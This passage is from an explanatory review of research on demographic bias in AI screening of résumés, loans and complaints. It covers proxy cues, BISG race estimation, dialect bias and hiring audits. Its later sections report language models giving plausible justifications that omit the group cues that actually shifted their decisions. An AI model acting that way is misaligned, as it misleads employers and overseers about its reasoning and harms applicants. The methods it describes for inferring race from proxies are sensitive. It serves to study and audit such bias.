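Invented résumés contain whatever cues the researchers put in. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) instead used about 709,000 real résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender. Men and women often have different jobs, which would make gender easy to guess from a résumé, but this would matter less among applicants for the same post. The researchers therefore paired 174,000 men with 174,000 women with similar experience, education and skills.

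The study measured how well a classifier could recover gender from a résumé using the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen man's résumé as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman's. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.85 on the full text, 0.78 after names, email addresses and web links were removed, and 0.75 after gendered words such as "salesman" were also removed. Removing hobbies as well made almost no difference. But on the same stripped text, BigBird, a 2020 language model that takes in whole documents and could use context and style as well as individual words, scored 0.82.

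The remaining words that most strongly indicated gender show how rule-based redaction fails. Some, such as "actress", "mom" and "his", should have been on the list of gendered words but evidently weren't. Others referred to institutions, including Wellesley, a women's college, and student societies identified by their Greek letters. Still others had no obvious connection with gender, yet "overhauled" and "aggressively" suggested a man, while "brainstormed" and "collaboratively" suggested a woman.

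If BigBird's scores for men and women form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.82 means the best guess of gender is right about 74% of the time. The R-squared for gender is then about 0.3, so a model trained on prejudiced past decisions would keep about 30% of an old penalty against women, even with the names, gendered words and hobbies gone.

Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted more and more of the words that BigBird relied on. Deleting 10,000 lowered the AUC to 0.72, and deleting 40,000 lowered it to 0.54. They could lower it to about 0.7 before a second model, trained to predict which applicants received callbacks, became less accurate. These results probably overstate how well deletion works, because they did not retrain the gender classifier after each step, and a classifier trained on the shortened résumés might have found other cues. The callback model's accuracy is also an imperfect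 measure of the useful information lost, since callbacks record recruiters' past choices, including any prejudiced ones.

The study covered only gender, and the two experiments on ethnicity used invented résumés, so none of the three shows how often a real résumé reveals race. Age is easy to estimate from the dates on a résumé. Someone who finished a first degree in 1998 was probably born around 1976. If a firm deletes the graduation year, the date of the first job gives nearly the same estimate. If it deletes every date, it can no longer tell two years of experience from twenty. Replacing dates with the number of years in each job keeps that information, but the total still reveals the applicant's minimum age.

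### Word choice in machine-written résumés

A language model that helps write an application can add cues about the applicant's group. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* tested this with 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company. Several models each wrote a résumé for every profile under 40 different names, producing 1,200 résumés per model. The name was the only difference between the male and female versions of a profile. The researchers then deleted names and personal details from the résumés and converted gendered job titles to a common form, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*.

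A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still identify which résumés had started with a woman's name. Its AUC was 0.90 for text by GPT-4o-mini, 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for the open model Qwen 3 8B. The best cue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which all three models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use a gendered word instead. The clean-up rule replaced both *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* with *Fach-mann/-frau*, which itself became a sign that the applicant was male.

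The classifier was trained on many labelled examples from the same model, which makes its task easier than judging résumés by different writers. Ethnicity barely leaked, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54 for Turkish against German names in the same three models. The gender result also depends on German, which often has both gendered and neutral words for the same job. An applicant can prevent this leak by leaving their name out of the request to the writing model, but an employer cannot prevent it by deleting the name from the finished résumé, because the name has already influenced the wording.

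### Surnames and addresses in credit files

A loan application contains less prose than a résumé, but it usually has an address, which can be used with a surname to estimate the applicant's race. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had to estimate it this way to check other loans for discrimination. It used the estimates in a series of cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013.

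The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the method, called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with a census list of 151,671 surnames, each with its racial breakdown. For example, 73% of people called Smith describe themselves as non-Hispanic white. It then updates that probability using the racial make-up of the applicant's census block group, a small neighbourhood. For each group $k$, let $q_k$ be the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to it, and let $h_k$ be the share of all its members in the country who live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant belongs to group $j$ is

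$$p_j=\frac{q_j h_j}{\sum_k q_k h_k}$$

where the sum covers all the groups. Suppose that 75% of people with some surname are white and 25% are Black, and that the area is home to two in every 100,000 white Americans and 20 in every 100,000 Black Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

$$\frac{0.25\times 20}{0.25\times 20+0.75\times 2}=0.77$$

The CFPB checked its estimates against 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. It had to drop another 12% of the sample, nearly always because the surname was not on the list. The table shows the AUC for identifying each group.

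| Group | Surname alone | Address alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| White | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Black | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Multiracial | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Deleting the name protects some groups more than others. Surnames are better than addresses for identifying Hispanic and Asian applicants, but the reverse is true for Black applicants, and the address stays in the file.

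These high AUCs measure how well the method ranks applicants across the whole sample. Only 6% of the applicants were Black, so even a high ranking can leave much doubt about whether a particular person is Black. The correlation between the address-only estimate and being Black was 0.58 (an R-squared of about 0.34), and adding the surname raised it to 0.70 (an R-squared of 0.49). If past decisions penalized Black applicants, a model trained on them could therefore reproduce about a third of that penalty from the address alone, and about half from the surname and address together.

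Turning the probabilities into yes-or-no labels shows the same limit. If the CFPB had counted applicants as Hispanic only when their probability of being Hispanic was at least 80%, 87% of the people it selected would have been Hispanic, but it would have missed 35% of Hispanic applicants. According to Auto Finance News, Marc Elliott, who helped develop BISG, argues that it is meant for studying large groups, not for guessing one person's race.

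The errors also follow a pattern. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note that BISG treats surname and address as unrelated within each race, though people often live near relatives who share their name. They show that putting some people in the wrong group mixes the estimated groups, which tends to shrink the measured gap between them. If the errors are also related to income or neighbourhood, the measured gap can instead be too large. *STRATA* (2025) cites a finding that such errors distorted measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%.

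Language models can make similar guesses from a name without census tables. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, found that models identified the race of US voters with up to 83.8% accuracy, against 78.0% for a version of BISG that also uses first names. An earlier paper by the same author, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), measured how much each field contributes, using 10,000 Florida voters divided equally among four groups. Gemini 3 Flash was right 69.7% of the time with the surname alone, 82.8% with the full name, and 83.8% with the full name and county. Redacting the name therefore removes much of the information about an applicant's group, and the county restores little of it. A street address would restore more, since neighbourhoods are much more segregated than counties.

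Spending can also reveal group membership if a lender collects bank statements. Regular donations to a mosque, transfers to relatives abroad and purchases of maternity clothes are proxies, and several proxies together are stronger evidence than one. Suppose that three kinds of payment are each three times as common in one group as among everyone else, and are independent of one another both within that group and outside it. An applicant who makes all three has 27 times the initial odds of belonging to the group. If the group makes up 6% of applicants, the probability rises to 63%.

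That example is invented, and ordinary credit records may be less revealing. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) describes a 2007 report in which the Federal Reserve concluded that credit characteristics do not act as a proxy for race or ethnicity. A history of balances and late payments reveals less about a person's background than a list of the shops and charities the person paid.

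### Stereotyped cues and leading questions

The scores from Singapore are probably too high for ordinary applications. Tan and colleagues chose stereotyped cues and put them in all four parts of the extra section, and they warn that the results may not extend to subtler cues that occur naturally. Their readers judged 89% of the résumés realistic, but a realistic résumé can still contain far more cues than most people's do. The Australian experiment is a better guide because its cues were subtle, and whether they revealed the applicant's group depended heavily on the model. The real American résumés show that gender, at least, can still be detected after redaction even when no one has added cues to them.

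An average also hides large differences in how much applications reveal. For 65% of Hispanic applicants in the CFPB's sample, the estimated probability of being Hispanic was above 80%, but for 15% it was below 10%. Résumés probably vary in a similar way. Redaction may hide the background of an applicant who lists running and cooking, but do almost nothing to hide that of an applicant who lists volunteering at a mosque.

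The questions may also have inflated the scores. Tan and colleagues told the models to act as a demography classifier, guess from stereotypes, and answer "unsure" only if a résumé had no cues. Chen and Xiao didn't encourage guessing and still got perfect recovery from explicit cues, but they too asked for the applicant's background. In screening, the question is who suits the job, and a model may answer it without identifying ethnicity, much as Llama 3 seemed to treat "black" and "white" as colours until a name made race obvious.

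A model can also treat members of a group differently without identifying the group. It could mark down an applicant for listing a kompang ensemble because of the words that surrounded "kompang" in its training text, without representing the applicant as Malay. Asking a model to guess the group can't show whether inferred group membership or word associations affect its screening decisions. Testing for either effect requires changing the cues and comparing the decisions.

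## Whether models act on the signals that remain

Researchers use paired tests to check whether models act on the cues that remain after redaction, changing a hobby, a college or a way of writing instead of a name. Several of these tests found gaps, some against minority applicants and some in their favour, but one found almost no effect.

### Languages and hobbies in Singapore

Tan and colleagues had models guess the backgrounds of invented Singaporean applicants from their résumés. They also had 18 models judge the same résumés for jobs. Most of these models date from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

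In one test, each of the 18 models compared two copies of a résumé, one with the section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies and one without it. The model judged each pair in both orders and could pick either copy or declare a tie, which counted as half a win. The table shows how often the copy with the section won, averaged over the models.

| Type of job (number of jobs) | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
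|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male (25) | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly female (25) | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Balanced (50) | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

Every figure is above 50%, so the models generally preferred the fuller résumé whichever group it suggested, but they did so most often when it suggested a Chinese applicant. Across all 100 jobs, the win rates work out at 63% for Chinese applicants, 60% for Caucasian, 59% for Malay and 58% for Indian.

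In the other test, the model scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group's résumés got the highest score given for the job. The average rate was about 30%, and the gap between the best and worst of the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender averaged 6.3 percentage points. The groups that did best and worst varied by model. Caucasian women did best and Malay women worst with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while Chinese men did best with Mistral Small 3.2. Telling four of the models that identical candidates should receive identical scores barely narrowed their average gap, from 6.7 percentage points to 6.1.

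The models largely agreed on the order of the eight groups, which is better evidence of bias than the gap between the best and worst groups, because chance alone would produce some gap. If the order were random, each group's average rank would be about 4.5. Chinese men averaged 1.3 in the comparison test and 2.3 in the scoring test, where Malay women came last with 6.6. Men also ranked above women in all four ethnic groups when the models scored résumés separately.

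This agreement doesn't prove that the models were responding to ethnicity. Each combination of ethnicity and gender had only five versions of the extra section, so one impressive activity, such as leading a robotics club, could improve a whole group's results in every model. Tan and colleagues reply that the ranking of ethnic groups was much the same in every type of job. The gap was also smaller in mostly male jobs such as software engineering, where robotics should help most, than in gender-balanced jobs.

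They also ran the comparison test on four models with résumés that added only the language line. All four chose the Chinese version most often, by 0.8 to 13.3 points over the lowest group. That version usually listed only Mandarin besides English, while the Caucasian version listed two other European languages, so the number of languages alone does not explain the result. However, about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and a model might treat Mandarin as useful at work even when the advertisement doesn't ask for it. The test cannot separate that judgment from a preference for Chinese applicants, and deleting the name would not prevent either.

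Asking models for a short explanation before the verdict made no consistent difference. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparison test and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring test, but it narrowed for nine of the 18 models in the comparison test and eight in the scoring test.

### A college in place of a name

Karvonen and Marks tested a more ordinary résumé detail, college affiliation. They anonymized the résumés from their experiments with names and added a line saying that the candidate was an active member of the alumni tech network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, so region should not explain a difference. As before, the prompt included text from Meta's careers page and one of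 the four instructions not to discriminate.

All four open models invited more candidates to interview when the line named a historically Black college, regardless of the instruction in the prompt. The table gives the gap in percentage points, where a negative number means the model invited more candidates when the line named Georgetown or Emory.

| Model | Range across the four instructions | Average | Average after editing out race and gender |
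|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 1.3 to 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 5.4 to 10.1 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.4 to 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4.5 to 13.1 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

In three of the models, the average gap was two-thirds to three-quarters as large as the gap that names had produced with the same prompt. In Gemma-2 27B, it was slightly larger. Deleting the name from a résumé that mentions such a college would therefore leave most of the preference in place.

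Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also indicates prestige. Their main evidence that race drives the effect is in the last column. They used a separate set of invented scenarios to measure how the models' internal representations differed between Black and white people, and between men and women. They then neutralised those differences while the models judged the college résumés. If the models had been responding only to prestige, the gaps should have changed little, but they mostly disappeared.

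The edit changed more than Gemma-3 12B's response to race, since it also raised the share of candidates the model accepted from 54% to 69%. Mistral Small gives clearer evidence that race caused the gap. Its gap nearly vanished even though its acceptance rate fell from 58% to 51%, which should have left at least as much room for one. The gap's direction is also evidence against prestige as the cause, because it favored candidates from colleges that usually rank below Georgetown and Emory in American league tables.

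### Dialect and writing style

An applicant's writing can also reveal their background. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in either African American Language or standard American English and had them complete sentences about the writer with a character trait or an occupation. The models linked African American Language with more negative traits, such as being dirty or lazy.

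According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the same models described African Americans more positively when the prompt named their race. The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained on human feedback. Both are now obsolete, but the result suggested that post-training could improve a model's response to the word "Black" without changing its response to the dialect.

Post-training might reinforce the prejudice. During training, developers often rate a model's answers with a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often rated texts in African American Language lower than matching texts in mainstream English. The reward models also predicted people's preferences about 4% less accurately for the African American Language texts.

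In a more recent paper, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The models rated 2,019 tweets in African American Language, and standard English versions of the same tweets, for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect size was the average difference in ratings between the two versions, divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

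When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated the standard version as more articulate, with effects of 0.59 to 0.69. The effect on determination was below 0.2. When they rated both versions together, the differences generally grew, by 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3, though other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase. Stating which dialect each tweet used made the side-by-side differences even larger in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, which is some evidence against the idea that naming a group makes models more careful.

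These ratings only loosely resemble hiring decisions. Few people write a résumé the way they tweet, and the paid workers who wrote the standard versions may have improved the writing in ways unrelated to dialect. In a more realistic test, *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o score anonymised interview transcripts. Those from India scored lower than those from the UK on all four job-related measures. But the transcripts came from different people, so some of the gap could reflect what they said rather than how they said it.

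The most careful test of writing style, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), used 1,000 American complaints about financial products. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles represented different combinations of age, education, social class and type of place. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

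The models gave slightly better remedies to older, college-educated and higher-class styles. However, the largest group gap in the rate of monetary awards was only 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles in GPT-4o-mini, with an adverse impact ratio of 0.95. Changes to relevant facts, such as adding a documented bank error, had effects at least 49 times as large as any style gap.

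Two versions of the same complaint still led to different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and about 3% with Jev. Most of these differences cancelled out across groups. Some rewrites changed a fact, but GPT-4o-mini's decisions differed almost as often among the rewrites that passed a check by two other models.

In an exploratory test, Priest asked the GPT models to guess the writers' backgrounds. GPT-4o-mini labelled 92% of the rewrites as college-educated, though half were meant to suggest only a high-school education. Its decisions nevertheless differed between the two styles, so a model may treat groups differently even if it is poor at identifying them.

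### A screening test with almost no effect

The strongest evidence that models do not act on these signals comes from the Australian résumés. Chen and Xiao had nine open models read each résumé with a job description, score it out of 100 and decide whether to shortlist the candidate. Any common difference in score between the minority and Anglo versions was smaller than 0.13 points. Most of the models shortlisted everyone, and the differences in the rest were well within the thresholds used to check legal compliance.

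The same models had correctly identified every applicant's background when the cues were explicit. The experiment shows that models can identify an applicant's group very accurately and still give its members nearly the same scores as other applicants.

This result does not show that each model treated every group equally, because the common effect would be zero if one model added two points for Vietnamese cues and another subtracted two. The shortlisting test was also easy to pass. Every résumé met all the mandatory requirements and 80% to 90% of the desirable ones, and a model that accepts every résumé will have no gap in acceptance rates between groups.

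### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Suppose a model gives 85, the top score, to 30% of group A's résumés and 25% of group B's, and gives 84 to all the others. The groups' average scores differ by 0.05 points, but their top-score rates differ by five percentage points. A difference too small to notice in Chen and Xiao's average could therefore produce a gap close to the one found in Singapore.

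The average scores in Singapore did not differ much either, usually falling within about 2% of the model's overall average, or a point or two out of 100. Chen and Xiao also calculated top-score rates, but with only 20 underlying résumés, the results were too imprecise to confirm or exclude a gap of a few points. Such small differences matter mainly when an employer interviews only the top scorers.

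Acceptance rates have a similar effect, because a preference changes a yes-or-no decision only for candidates near the threshold. Meta's text widened Mistral Small's gap between Black and white names and also cut the model's acceptance rate from 87% to 40%. Shortlisting nearly every candidate in Australia could have hidden a preference in the same way.

Stronger cues should also produce larger gaps. In the complaints experiment, GPT-4o-mini's education gap was 0.053 steps on the three-step scale of remedies when the writing style clearly suggested a level of education, and 0.009 when it did not. The Singaporean résumés combined four stereotyped cues, while two-thirds of the Australian résumés with cues had weaker ones. But cue strength is not a full explanation, because even if the explicit cues accounted for all of the common effect in Australia, that effect would be at most about 0.4 points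 among the résumés that contained them.

The choice of models also affected the results. Qwen3 14B, which appears in both experiments, had one of the smallest gaps in Singapore, at 3.9 points averaged over all the tests, while Gemma 3 12B had the largest, at 12. Chen and Xiao tested only open models of modest size, so their result may not extend to the commercial models that many employers use. Newer models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Gemini 3 Pro had a gap of 10 points in Singapore, compared with 3.7 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

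Comparing candidates side by side increased the dialect effect, but in Singapore the average gap was nearly the same whether models compared résumés or scored them separately. Chen and Xiao found that forcing a model to choose between candidates can create an apparent bias, but Tan and colleagues allowed ties.

None of this explains why the American college cues helped Black candidates while the Singaporean cues put Malay and Indian candidates behind Chinese ones. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race in the United States without doing the same for ethnic groups in Singapore. That would also fit the older finding that models responded favorably to an explicit mention of Black Americans but unfavorably to their dialect. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments compared the same model before and after such training.

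### Why stated reasons do not settle the question

An employer can't reliably tell from a model's explanation whether a cue affected the decision. Most applications contain some reasons to accept and some to reject, so the strengths and weaknesses an explanation cites can all be real even if the applicant's group affected how much weight the model gave each one.

In one example from Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet judged the same résumé, with about 20 years of experience mostly in military IT, under two names. It chose Tamika Williams for an interview on the grounds that her core skills were transferable, but rejected Todd Baker for an outdated résumé format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Its explanation for Williams mentioned similar weaknesses but treated them as minor. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so the inconsistency is visible only when they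 are compared.

The researchers also searched the explanations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave in settings where the models' decisions showed a significant gap. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender as a reason. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more revealing on hard problems, which a model has to work through step by step. A model can judge a résumé without working step by step and still produce a plausible justification.

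Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for details that affect a model's decisions without being consistently cited in its reasoning. One language model read a sample of applications and proposed details that might affect decisions. The system then wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the detail and one with less, and the model under test reasoned about each version before deciding. The system flagged a detail if changing it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

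The researchers tested seven models, mostly from 2025, on hiring, loans and university admissions. All the gender and race effects they flagged favoured women and minorities, and those in hiring were about three to five percentage points. Several other effects came from details that would survive the deletion of a name:

| Task | Detail | Models affected | Increase in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
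| Hiring | Ability to speak Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 points |
| Loans | Proficiency in English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3 and 4.4 points |

The job in the hiring test did not require Spanish, and a follow-up test suggested that QwQ-32B was responding to the language's ethnic or cultural associations, not just to the ability to speak a second language. The pattern in the loan decisions could disadvantage immigrants and people with less education, even though the same models showed no hidden preference against minorities when the application stated race.

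In another loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed cited religion. In one pair, one response described the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern, while the other described the same debt as outweighed by good credit.

The method has weaknesses. A rewritten application may differ in more than the intended detail, and a quality check discarded 42% of the proposed details for reasons like this. The model that looked for mentions agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time. When they disagreed, it tended to find mentions where the reviewers saw none, which would make the method miss some hidden effects. The method also cannot find an effect that no one has proposed.

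Mentioning a detail does not prove that it affected the decision, either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, while in lending it noted such details and described them as irrelevant. A lender would still have to change the detail and rerun the application to check whether it affected the decision.

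## What hiring audits have found, and how far their design explains it

Most audits of language models in hiring are paired tests that change the applicant's name, and their results conflict. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) found that résumé-matching models usually preferred white and male names. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models generally rated women and minorities moderately higher. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (Jiafu An and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study in which models favoured women but mostly marked down Black men. All three audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so their results may not describe current models.

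Two audits from 2026 cover newer models. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models that were current in mid-2026 and found no reliable gap. They argue that an audit's design can affect its result as much as the applicants' demographics do.

Two further studies measured gaps across whole pools of applicants. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) generated its pool from US population statistics. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used real applicants. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, which sells a competing screening model.

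| Audit | Models | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 matching models | 554 résumés under different names | White names ahead in 85% of tests, men's in 52% |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8, from 2023–24 | 801 real teacher applications, with names and pronouns changed | Women and minorities rated moderately higher |
| VoxDev | 5, from 2023–24 | About 361,000 invented résumés | In GPT-3.5, women 0.45 points out of 100 above men; Black men 0.30 below white men |
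| Anzenberg and colleagues | 9, from 2024–25 | About 10,000 real candidate–job pairs, names removed | Lowest adverse impact ratio by race between 0.64 and 0.81 |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 text models | 60,884 generated résumés | Gender gaps from 2.8 points out of 100 towards women to 2.4 towards men |
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023–26 | 24,024 pairs | 2.1 points towards white names in the oldest model; up to 3.0 towards Black names in the rest |
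| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5, from 2026 | 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and triage, under 40 names | None of 36 planned comparisons significant |

### Results on older models

Wilson and Caliskan ran 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. Men's names did significantly better in 52% of the tests and women's in 11%. Black men's names never did better than white men's. Name frequency may partly explain both this result and the overall racial gap, because the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large text corpus. Among Black names, women's did better in 67% of tests and men's in 15%, the reverse of the overall gender pattern. Frequency does not explain this difference, because the names of Black men and Black women were about equally common.

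Gaebler and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 rated women and minorities higher, and it still did so when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the transcripts, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

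An and colleagues randomly assigned qualifications to invented résumés. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. With equal numbers of men and women, the gap between Black and white applicants would be only 0.07 points, so an audit of race alone would almost have missed the penalty for Black men. These differences matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced the roughly 35% of applicants who scored at least 80, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance than white men, while Black women would be 1.7 points more likely and white women 1.4 points more likely.

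### Fourteen models on the same applications

Gao and colleagues used 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of profiles for each. In the table, positive gaps favour white or male names, and "n.s." means the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The last column shows the share of pairs in which the white-named and Black-named versions got different answers.

| Model (roughly oldest first) | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points | Pairs with different answers |
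|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
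| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | not tested | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

To check whether a gap could be chance, Gao and colleagues used *McNemar's test*, which ignores every pair whose two versions got the same answer. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the white-named version got a "yes", and $c$ the number in which only the Black-named version did. If neither kind of name had an advantage, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

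$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, $b=953$ and $c=443$, which gives $509^2/1396$, or about 186. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts are 871 and 904, and the value is only 0.6.

The four pairs for each advertisement are not independent, so Gao and colleagues also computed confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole advertisements. This did not change the conclusions. In 14 independent tests of unbiased models, there would be about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level. After a correction for this, the racial gaps in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are no longer significant, but the other seven gaps in favour of Black names remain significant.

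GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in this audit, so the evidence for a reversal between generations depends heavily on it, and other audits found different biases in it. It favoured white and male names when Gao and colleagues asked for "yes" or "no", but it rated women and minorities higher in the Texas applications, and women higher but Black men lower in An's résumés. The audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI updated under the same name. The tasks also differed, and GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of Gao's profiles, so the measured gap concerns only candidates near the bottom of the pool, whereas ratings can show a preference among candidates of any strength. The finding about later models is more secure, since none of 13 models from eight developers significantly favoured white names.

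### Decisions that change without an average gap

GPT-5.4-mini had no significant racial gap, but it gave the two profiles different answers in 7.4% of pairs, a higher rate than GPT-3.5-turbo's. GPT-oss-120b accepted only 13% of profiles. It would have rejected more than two-fifths of the white-named candidates it accepted if they had had the paired Black name, and about as many of the accepted Black-named candidates if they had had the white one.

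Names may not have caused all these changes. Even at temperature zero, a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next because of the provider's hardware and software. Gao and colleagues did not include pairs that used the same name twice, which would have shown how often this happens.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) did include such a comparison. Four models, the newest from 2024, wrote nearly a million summaries of invented résumés. Each summary had three factual sentences and one evaluating the candidate's fit for the job. The wording varied slightly more when the name changed than when the researchers reran the same name. The facts stayed largely stable, but the evaluations varied in a small share of cases, enough to make a model's later hiring judgments less stable. Nghiem and colleagues call this *symmetric instability* because no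 group consistently gains or loses, so a test of group averages would miss it.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found similar results for Indian surnames. It compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which have special constitutional protection, with other surnames on résumés for 14 jobs. None of the four recent open models tested showed a significant difference in scores or shortlisting. But when one résumé for an IT job lacked two required qualifications, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Nadar is one of the protected surnames. Both versions had scored 85 with the qualifications included. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some favoured the protected surname, so these cases show how much individual scores can differ but not how often they do.

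### Pay, age and disability

The direction of a gap can also depend on what the employer asks. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, three questions about the same résumés. Across the models, women were 14% more likely to get a "yes" on hiring than men with identical résumés, and the models generally rated women as more qualified. Most models still recommended lower pay for women, but the overall gap was less than three cents on the dollar.

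*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pay gap with 2,484 résumés and five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The models estimated a higher salary for the male version, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average, whether acting as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. But the male and female versions also described the candidate differently, for example as a "technical lead" or a "people manager". In a follow-up with otherwise identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter and one of four acting as an expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

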